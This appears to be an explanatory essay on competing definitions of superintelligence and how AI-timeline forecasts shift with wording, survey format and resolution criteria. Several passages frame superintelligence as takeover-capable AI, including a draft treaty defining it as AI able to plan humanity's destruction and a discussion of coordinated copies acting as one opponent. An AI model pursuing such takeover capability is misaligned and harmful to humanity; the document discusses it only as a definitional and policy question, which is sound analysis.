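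- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight given to the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score across all environments.

A score like this rewards breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, so it carries little weight. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic program that learns which actions usually earn rewards would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

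The measure does not depend on substrate because its formula uses only the agent's inputs and outputs. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings and mention that it could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. An enhanced person, a brain emulation and a neural network could therefore all receive a score, which makes this the only any-intellect definition among the current definitions considered here.

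Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given description requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from slow programs that eventually stop. A practical test can only approximate the score by trying the agent in a limited sample of environments.

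The formula also has no threshold above which an agent counts as superintelligent. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suggest that a person might not do much better than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses.

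Researchers also disagree about how to weight environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of the principle to define intelligence.

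The weights can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose there are only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, the other with a complexity of 6 bits and a weight of 1/64. One agent earns 0.6 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one, for a score of about 0.078. Another earns 0.5 and 0.9, for a score of about 0.077. The first agent ranks slightly higher, even though the second has a much higher unweighted average. Genewein and colleagues accept that the measure could be restricted to tasks that matter to people, or could give those tasks more weight. That would make the score more relevant to a forecast, but someone would have to choose the tasks.

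*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a testable definition of superintelligence. An AI attempts a large set of tasks, grouped into families of at least five, and receives a quality score between 0 and 1 on each task. To reach the superintelligence level, it must beat groups of experts by a set margin in every family. This gives a clear result, but the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. For example, if the required margin is 0.05 and the experts already score 0.97 in one family, no system can pass. An AI could also pass while remaining weak at something the designers left out.

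### A definition based on danger

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI defines ASI as AI whose abilities would let it plan and carry out humanity's destruction. This fits the treaty's purpose better than a comparison with experts, since governments would not ban an AI merely because it was better than people at harmless tasks such as accounting.

But whether an AI meets the definition depends on the world's defenses as well as the AI's abilities. If governments made it much harder to release a deadly virus or attack power grids, a system that had counted as an ASI might no longer qualify. Officials also can't confirm directly that a system meets the definition, because the only conclusive test is the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

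The treaty's restrictions therefore apply before anyone has identified an ASI. It prohibits training any AI with more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, and requires approval and monitoring for training that uses between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It also restricts research that could make AI more capable without extra computing power. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they accept that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, used about four times as much computing power as the limit allows and was not a superintelligence, so crossing the limit should not be used as evidence that superintelligence has arrived.

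### Superintelligence as a product

Companies also use "superintelligence" for products that would not meet most of these definitions. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), begins with a conventional definition, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. But Suleyman wants Microsoft to build systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy, because he thinks they would be easier to control.

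His main example is "medical superintelligence", which he expects within a few years. He describes it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis and highly capable planning and prediction in clinics. As evidence of progress, he cites a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the difficult cases published by a leading medical journal, while human doctors solved about 20% at most.

Suleyman's medical superintelligence could be a very valuable product, but it lacks the breadth of an ASI. Morris and colleagues would call it narrow AI, and Genewein and colleagues exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain. The product would also need only expert-level performance, while Suleyman's own general definition requires performance far beyond that of humans. If Microsoft announced a medical superintelligence next year, forecasters should not count it as the arrival of ASI.

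Meta has used the phrase "personal superintelligence" for an assistant that helps people pursue their own goals. This describes who the AI serves, not how capable it must be. An assistant could help its user write emails and plan holidays without outperforming anyone at anything. Meta may sincerely aim to build much more capable systems, but launching a product under that name would not show that it had succeeded.

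### One system, eleven definitions

| Definition | Who may qualify | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | AI | Every individual | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead | A benchmark that does not exist yet |
| Future of Life Institute | AI | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as summarised by Scher and colleagues | AI | Humans | All cognitive tasks | Substantial | None |
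| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | AI that could set its own goals | Human beings | Virtually all domains | Any lead | None |
| OpenAI, as reported by Fortune | AI | All humans put together | Not specified | Any lead | None |
| *Keep the Future Human* | AI | Any person or group | Intellectual feats | Does what they can't do | None |
| Genewein and colleagues | AI, including many copies | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | Better results, about ten times faster | A contest that nobody can hold |
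| Legg and Hutter | Any agent | None | All computable environments | No threshold | A score that nobody can compute |
| Chojecki | AI | Groups of experts | Every family of tasks tested | Set in advance | A set of scored tasks |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | AI | Humanity, as an opponent | Whatever destruction requires | Enough to succeed | No safe test |
| Suleyman | AI | Human performance | All tasks, but one domain for products | Far beyond | None for the general definition |

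Solo is an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition because no individual can match it. It also meets the Future of Life Institute's definition and the one in Scher and colleagues' summary of the book, if "humans" means individuals and Solo's lead is large enough. Under the definition in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, Solo must also be able to set its own goals. Solo may or may not meet Suleyman's general definition, because he does not specify whose performance a system must far exceed. It would easily qualify as a medical superintelligence, but so would a system that could only do medicine.

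Solo fails OpenAI's definition because a large organisation, which is only a small part of humanity, can beat it. It fails the definition in *Keep the Future Human* for the same reason, and would count there as "full" AGI, which performs roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Genewein and colleagues would also not count it as ASI. But they accept that a system at expert level across many tasks, which is slightly less capable than Solo, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

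It is unclear whether Solo would meet the remaining definitions. Solo might beat five experts on Chojecki's tasks but lose to five thousand, so the result depends on the size of the group. Legg and Hutter's formula would give Solo a score but sets no threshold for superintelligence. Under the draft treaty, losing to a large organisation at designing airliners would not prove that Solo was safe, because an attacker may need only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. Anyone judging Solo's safety would need to know what it could gain access to and how well people could respond.

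Running many copies of Solo could change several of these answers. Suppose the company runs 50,000 copies, and they cooperate as well as people do. Each copy is better than the best individual, so together they should beat 50,000 human experts at most things. If they are also fast enough, they could meet Genewein and colleagues' definition without improving the underlying model. Getting from the individual standard to the group standard may then depend less on inventing a more intelligent AI than on having enough computers and getting the copies to work together.

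### Does the word need a qualifier?

In January 2026, people concerned with AI safety debated online whether "superintelligence" had become too weak a term for what worried them most. One proposal used "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could keep up only by greatly enhancing their own intelligence or relying on other powerful AI. "Superintelligence" alone could then include more moderate systems like Solo.

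The argument for the new term was that people will keep using a simple, impressive word for the most capable systems they have, even if those systems excel at some programming tasks but lose track of longer ones. Specialists who insist on the older meaning will then spend much of their time correcting others. The meaning of a clumsier phrase is easier to preserve because fewer people will want to use it for other things.

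Critics replied that the older meaning was still in use and worth defending. Reference works continue to quote Bostrom's definition, which requires broad superiority. If beating most people at a few tasks were enough, Deep Blue and perhaps even a pocket calculator would have counted as superintelligences. Some thought the proposal gave up a useful word to marketers.

Company language gives some support to the claim that the word has weakened, since "medical superintelligence" drops the requirement of breadth. But definitions written for research and campaigns have mostly kept that requirement. Even before the recent marketing, the word had no settled meaning on whether to compare AI with individuals or groups, since Bostrom's own two definitions name different comparison groups.

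Another objection was that "overwhelming" describes the result of a conflict, which depends on more than intelligence. An AI less capable than a whole society might still defeat it if the society used only a fraction of its resources against the AI. The proposer accepted that the term depends on how strong society is, and thought this was useful because people can avoid being overwhelmed by strengthening society as well as by not building the AI. For a forecaster it is a drawback, because better defences could delay the date of an overwhelming superintelligence without slowing AI progress. Another participant suggested "takeover-capable AI", which also depends on society's strength but makes this obvious.

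The participants also disagreed about what to compare. One argued that counting copies of an AI separately makes little sense if they can coordinate, and that the cautious approach is to compare all the machine intelligence that can act together with the human intelligence that people can coordinate. On that view, Solo's 50,000 copies are one opponent, and eight billion people who can't agree on a response are much weaker than one would expect from their number. An adjective can't convey these distinctions, so a forecaster who means "better than any individual" or "better than humanity working together" should use those words.

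## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

AI researchers have given median dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost identical. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116.

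In its survey, AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defined "full automation of labor" as the point when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

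*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* randomly assigned the question about tasks to 1,714 people and the question about occupations to 774 others. The gap between the two forecasts is therefore a difference between groups and does not show that any individual contradicted themselves.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event became 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of the event within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. On the question about tasks, both groups had the same definition, but those who gave years reached a 50% chance 17 years from 2023, in 2040, and those who gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

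*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the same effect in the question about when machines could replace retail salespeople. Respondents asked for a probability for 2043 gave a median of 50%. Of those asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

The form of the answer can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the gap appears in both halves of the survey. These are the median answers in Adamczewski's analysis, before any curve-fitting:

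| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

A headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts averages the respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If five researchers give an event probabilities of 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%, the average is 30% and the median is 0%. The choice matters most for occupations, where Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. With AI Impacts' method, the forecast for occupations does not reach 80% until 2843.

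### Are tasks and occupations different events?

An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job. At any date $t$, the probabilities should therefore satisfy

$$P(\text{every occupation by } t) \geq P(\text{every task by } t)$$

The survey found the reverse. In 2047 the forecast for tasks was 50%, while the forecast for occupations was still below 20%.

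One explanation is that respondents had different events in mind. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that they may have imagined a world in which AI is better at everything but people keep a few jobs, such as priest. The instructions ruled this out, since respondents had to ignore the advantages of being human and consider only feasibility, but some may have forgotten this by the time they answered. Others may have thought that a machine could beat people at each part of a job and still fail to combine the parts, although combining them is arguably another task.

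80,000 Hours also suggests that respondents did not think carefully. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise describes the results as full of contradictions.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they identify two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption would make the forecast earlier, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap. In Adamczewski's figures, the forecast for occupations reached 20% in 2051, when the forecast for tasks was already above 50%. If the assumption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe there was a more than 60% chance that such a disruption would prevent full automation by 2051.

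The other difference is that people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This could have pushed their answers later by drawing attention to the hardest cases. If so, the later date is not necessarily worse, because "every task" includes those hard cases too, and people who were asked about tasks may have overlooked them.

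AI Impacts' newest results, collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026, have the same pattern. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for occupations to 2098. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

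| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap is therefore not due to one unusual sample. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. New evidence about AI should not make jobs look much harder to automate while making tasks look slightly easier. The early samples were fairly small, with 352 respondents in 2016 according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), so some of this movement may be noise.

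Most of the gap probably comes from inconsistent answers to closely related questions. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people both questions in random order, with the same assumptions and no list of jobs beforehand. If the gap disappeared, the wording and order would explain it. If it remained, the researchers could ask each person which jobs would survive after machines had mastered every task.

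Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations and gets a median of 2073. Combining them is sensible if both groups were forecasting the same event, but if the events differ, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. He also found that reports of the survey mention the date for tasks far more often than the later date for occupations, so most readers see only the earlier one.

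### Raising an explicit threshold

The effect of a definition is easier to interpret when only one threshold changes. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the share of paid human tasks that AI could do. The median estimates were 21.5% at the time of the survey, 40% in 5 years and 60% in 10. The median forecast put a 50% chance of AI that could do 90% of the tasks 25 years away. Raising the threshold to 99% of the tasks doubled this to 50 years.

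Raising the required breadth from 90% to 99% doubled the wait and moved the date from 2043 to 2068. These answers are consistent, since the last few tasks should take longer. A judge could reasonably take "virtually all" in a definition of superintelligence to mean either percentage, so the interpretation can make a large difference to the date.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe another test. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. Afterwards, it asked participants how likely AGI and "transformative AI" each were by 2070. It defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, or AI that transformed the world just as profoundly. It defined "transformative AI" by its economic effect, a year in which world output was more than 15%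 above that of any earlier year.

| Median probability by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI | 3.8% | 16% |

Almost the same people answered both questions in the same survey, so new evidence can't explain the difference. If extreme growth would require AGI, the medians imply that superforecasters saw roughly a 30% chance of such growth by 2070 if AGI arrived by then, compared with about 64% for experts. The groups therefore disagreed about AI's economic effects as well as its arrival, which a survey that asked only about transformative AI would not have shown.

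Forecasters in the tournament also predicted when Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Among superforecasters who later completed the follow-up survey, the median probability was 21% by 2050, higher than the 13% for AGI by 2070 under the survey's definition. If both questions described the same event, the later date should have had the higher probability. The difference may be partly because Bostrom could recognise an AGI before it was cheap enough to replace everyone. This comparison is weaker evidence about definitions than the table above, because only 26 to 31 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom, compared with 78 for the follow-up question, and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy.

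### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about AGI again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, an expert who gave the panel's median answers would have a median date of about 2057.

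The institute's definition is much more demanding than one that sets AGI at the level of a typical person. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, and running the AI may cost at most five times as much as human labour.

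Panel members gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year in which this would happen. That year could be later than the year the system first existed if its abilities were hard to measure, or earlier if the panel accepted an impressive system that fell slightly short of the definition. According to a discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute revised an earlier report after an error involving a similar question, which asked people to predict others' judgements.

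A footnote to the 2026 results gives a different definition, which requires AI to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but it does not mention every occupation. If some respondents used one definition and some the other, the median combines forecasts of two different things.

This panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042 even though its event looks easier overall, so the definitions do not explain the difference. AI Impacts required machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The institute's AGI could fail at all physical work and a tenth of other tasks, and could cost five times as much as a human. Its 90th-percentile standard may be higher, though, because AI Impacts did not specify how good the "human workers" were. The later date probably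 reflects the different respondents, the need for the panel to agree, or the way the question was asked.

### How long from human-level AI to superintelligence?

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early attempt to measure the delay between human-level AI and superintelligence, using a survey from 2012 and 2013. Respondents were first asked when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They were then asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. The median answers were 10% and 75%. If the probability rises steadily between those points, the median delay is about 19 years.

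Asking how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI was better than asking for a single date, because a reader can add the delay to any forecast for human-level AI. However, the sample was unusual. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and was also the most eager to take part. People who choose to work on general AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

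AI Impacts later put a similar question to a much larger sample. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The same calculation gives a median delay of about 24 years. The 30-year probability had been 50% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Both figures are lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75%, but their question required superiority in only "most" professions, so AI Impacts' respondents did not necessarily expect slower progress.

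A forecaster who accepts AI Impacts' 2023 medians and thinks the delay does not depend on when high-level machine intelligence arrives can turn them into a minimum forecast for superintelligence. There is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 60% chance that vastly better AI follows within 30 years, so the chance of the latter by 2077 is at least

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$$

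The true figure would be higher, because AI could reach high-level machine intelligence after 2047 and still become vastly better by 2077. Even so, treating 2047 as the date of superintelligence would leave out the decades-long delay that respondents expected.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) separately. AGI meant a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and ASI meant one that considerably exceeds the best experts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, but only 5.9% thought ASI did. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, just over half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought ASI would. The sample is too small to settle any dates, but it shows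 that some researchers think AGI has arrived and superintelligence is still to come.

### Forecasting a chain of milestones

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, divides the path to ASI into stages. AI first takes over the coding at a leading AI company, then surpasses the company's researchers, then matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally far surpasses them. Each stage can shorten the next, because AI that automates research speeds up the development of better AI.

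If $T_R$ is the date of a superhuman AI researcher and $G$ is the time from there to ASI, then

$$T_{ASI} = T_R + G$$

This makes the reasons for a forecast easier to see. Two people can agree about when AI will automate AI research but disagree about $G$, perhaps because one expects a shortage of computing power. The project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That is a forecast of $T_R$, so a reader needs a distribution for $G$ to turn it into a forecast for ASI.

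It is tempting to add the median of $G$ to the median of $T_R$, but this can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the AI researcher arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2040. She also gives a 60% chance that ASI takes one more year and a 40% chance that it takes 15. The medians are 2028 and one year, which add up to 2029. But if the two stages are independent, both have to go quickly for ASI to arrive in 2029, and the chance of that is only 36%:

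| ASI arrives in | Probability | Probability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 36% | 36% |
| 2041 | 24% | 60% |
| 2043 | 24% | 84% |
| 2055 | 16% | 100% |

The true median is 2041. If the second stage were fast whenever the first was fast and slow whenever it was slow, the chance of ASI in 2029 would be 60% and the median would be 2029 instead. A forecast built from milestones therefore has to specify how the stages are related.

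The same method can separate what AI is able to do from what people use it for. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a median date of 2034. It gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs within 10 years of AGI, and a 25% chance that this will take less than 3 years. The same forecaster could therefore give a date in the 2030s for AI that can do most knowledge-work jobs and a date in the 2040s for AI that does half of them, without changing any belief about the technology.

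### New evidence or a new question?

Isolating the effect of wording requires comparing answers that similar people gave at about the same time. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the dates for a question about "tasks" and a question about "occupations" were 69 years apart, though the questions also differed in other ways. Asking for probabilities rather than years moved the date by 17 years.

The effect of new evidence is easier to see when the wording stays the same. Between 2016 and 2024, AI Impacts' date for tasks moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years earlier. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and respondents saw broad progress in AI.

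AI Impacts expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, which could also have caused that change, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original ones. Even the 2023 respondents whose answer format produced later dates expected high-level machine intelligence in 34 years, compared with 37 for the combined 2022 sample. Together, these results are strong evidence that opinions really changed.

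The 2042 date comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, more than 18 months before AI Impacts published them, so it does not reflect progress in 2025 or 2026. A newspaper reader who saw the date in September 2026 could easily have mistaken it for a response to that summer's news.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* points out that a group's average forecast can change when different people are forecasting, even if no one changes their mind. Following the same forecasters over time avoids this problem. The same source reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. A reader still has to check that they kept the same definition.

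### Which dates are about superintelligence?

Most of the published dates are for AGI or for a milestone on the way to ASI:

| Forecast | Event | Can it serve as a date for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: probably 2027, without a slowdown | Superhuman AI researcher | No, because it covers only AI research |
| *My AI Opinions*: 2034 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No |
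| Gruetzemacher and colleagues: 2043 and 2068 | AI able to do 90% or 99% of paid tasks | No, because matching workers is enough |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 2047 and 2050, if before 2100 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | No |
| AI Impacts' latest survey, reported by Portfolio: 2042 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Only under some definitions |
| AI Impacts' latest survey, reported by Portfolio: 2098 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Only under some definitions |

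Metaculus's questions about AGI belong with the forecasts that can't serve as dates for superintelligence.

AI Impacts' dates are harder to classify. Although "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like AGI, it means a machine that beats people at every task, which is more breadth than most definitions of ASI require. Morris and colleagues require only that an ASI outperform every individual by any margin, so they could count this machine as superintelligent if AI Impacts' "human workers" includes the best ones. In that case, 2042 would be a forecast for ASI. Bostrom also requires AI to greatly exceed human performance, and Genewein and colleagues require it to beat tens of thousands of experts working together. AI Impacts' question includes neither requirement, so anyone using those definitions would have to add a delay to 2042.

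## How can a question about superintelligence be written so that it can be resolved?

People can resolve a question about superintelligence if its rules specify what evidence counts and who decides. Many published forecasts have no such rules. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction a year later. Benaich's report graded the previous year's ten predictions, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none.

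A question can be resolved by a list of tests, one person's judgement, a panel's decision or observed effects in the world. Each method can err in a different way, so the choice depends partly on which errors a forecaster can tolerate.

### Tests that anyone can check

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI that rely on tests. The easier one is about a "weakly general" AI system. In an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system had to do four things:

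- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that pass as human in typed conversation
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
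- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

A typical college-educated person was supposed to find all of these easy. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the system's developers would settle the question. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would decide by majority vote.

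The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria, which only some humans need to be able to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges try to expose the machine. It must also assemble a model car from instructions, solve programming problems and answer questions on many subjects.

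Forecasts for both systems moved much earlier in the autumn of 2026, according to copies of Metaculus' question list:

| Date of copy | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The middle half of the October forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The first of those dates had already passed, so the forecast put about a 25% chance on dates in the past. The question could still resolve to a past date because, under the early rules, the official date is when a system's abilities become public, even if the judges decide later that it qualified. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists, while others may have left old forecasts in place.

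The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow a weakly general one. The median forecast was 32.6 months in October 2025 and 28.1 months a year later. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, which would put superintelligence ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians can't simply be added, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the result shows why it is risky to build a date for superintelligence from questions with different criteria.

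### Do narrow tests add up to general intelligence?

Passing Metaculus's tests does not prove that a system is general. A company could train one neural network on pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it might be poor at everything else. Defenders of the questions cite the requirement that a single "unified" system pass every test. That requirement rules out a bundle of separate programs, but it allows one network trained only for the tests. The rules also limit practice on SAT exams and on the game itself, but they don't stop a developer from training a system on very similar games.

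The Turing test is harder to pass by narrow training, because a judge can raise any subject. Much of the evidence for generality therefore comes from this one test, and its result depends on the judges' skill.

In April 2026, the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that Metaculus's harder question is still too easy, though very few people had bet. The market's creator worries that a model unable to develop truly new abilities for itself could satisfy Metaculus's rules.

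Tests are useful because people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on a score. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test, so forecasters don't have to guess a judge's opinion. They can also see in advance how the tests differ from the broader idea of AGI. A reader who thinks the tests are too easy can expect real AGI to come later than the forecast.

This advantage disappears if the rules leave out how to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. If a question had asked when an AI would first score 90%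 on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness, the model would have passed with one harness and failed with the other.

The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the score with OpenAI's features shows what the model can do with software built for it. A resolvable question has to specify the harness, the version of the test, the number of attempts, any spending limit and the organisation that runs the test.

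*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes a good example of such a clause. Its prediction about AI playing Pokémon specified "no special fine-tuning" and allowed only a generic scaffold, or harness, that gave the AI no more help than the one in *Claude Plays Pokemon*. Naming an existing scaffold gives a judge something definite to compare with, although the judge still has to decide whether a new one helps more.

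### One person's judgement

Some questions rely on one person's judgement instead of a test, and on Manifold that person can be the market's creator. The market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is on whether the first superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. It stood at 64% in April 2025. Its creator will resolve it by personal judgement, guided by clarifications from Jacy Anthis, who made the original prediction.

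In the comments, one user suggested that several AIs might each be superintelligent in different domains without any being general. Anthis replied that a superintelligence has to be general, because otherwise the rules would need exceptions to exclude current AI. This is sensible, but anyone who bet before reading the reply may have been predicting a different event.

A detailed definition can leave just as much to the judge. Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* requires machines "distinctly superior to the best human brains in every field", and lists emotional intelligence among those fields. In April 2025, a series of markets with these criteria gave a 6% chance of ASI before 2027, 33% before 2031 and 50% before 2034. The definition doesn't specify how to measure emotional intelligence or how finely to divide human activity into fields, so one judge might accept an impressive new model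 immediately while another might wait decades for it to master the last field.

When one person decides, forecasters have to predict the judge as well as the technology. Let $E$ be the event that superintelligence arrives by the deadline. If the judge would recognise it with probability $a$, and would wrongly announce it with probability $b$ when it had not arrived, the chance of a "yes" is

$$a\,P(E) + b\,(1-P(E))$$

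Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 20%, $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%. The market should stand at 34%, with nearly half of that coming from futures in which the judge is wrong. A reader who takes 34% as the chance of superintelligence would overestimate it by 14 percentage points, even if every trader had reasoned perfectly.

A judge with an established reputation may reduce this problem. Besides its question on the "Probability of Bostrom affirming AGI", the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had a test-based question about advanced AI, with a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields, programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar and the institute published forecasts for both, so it is possible to compare the two methods:

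| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| Median year for passing the tests | 2060 | 2046 |

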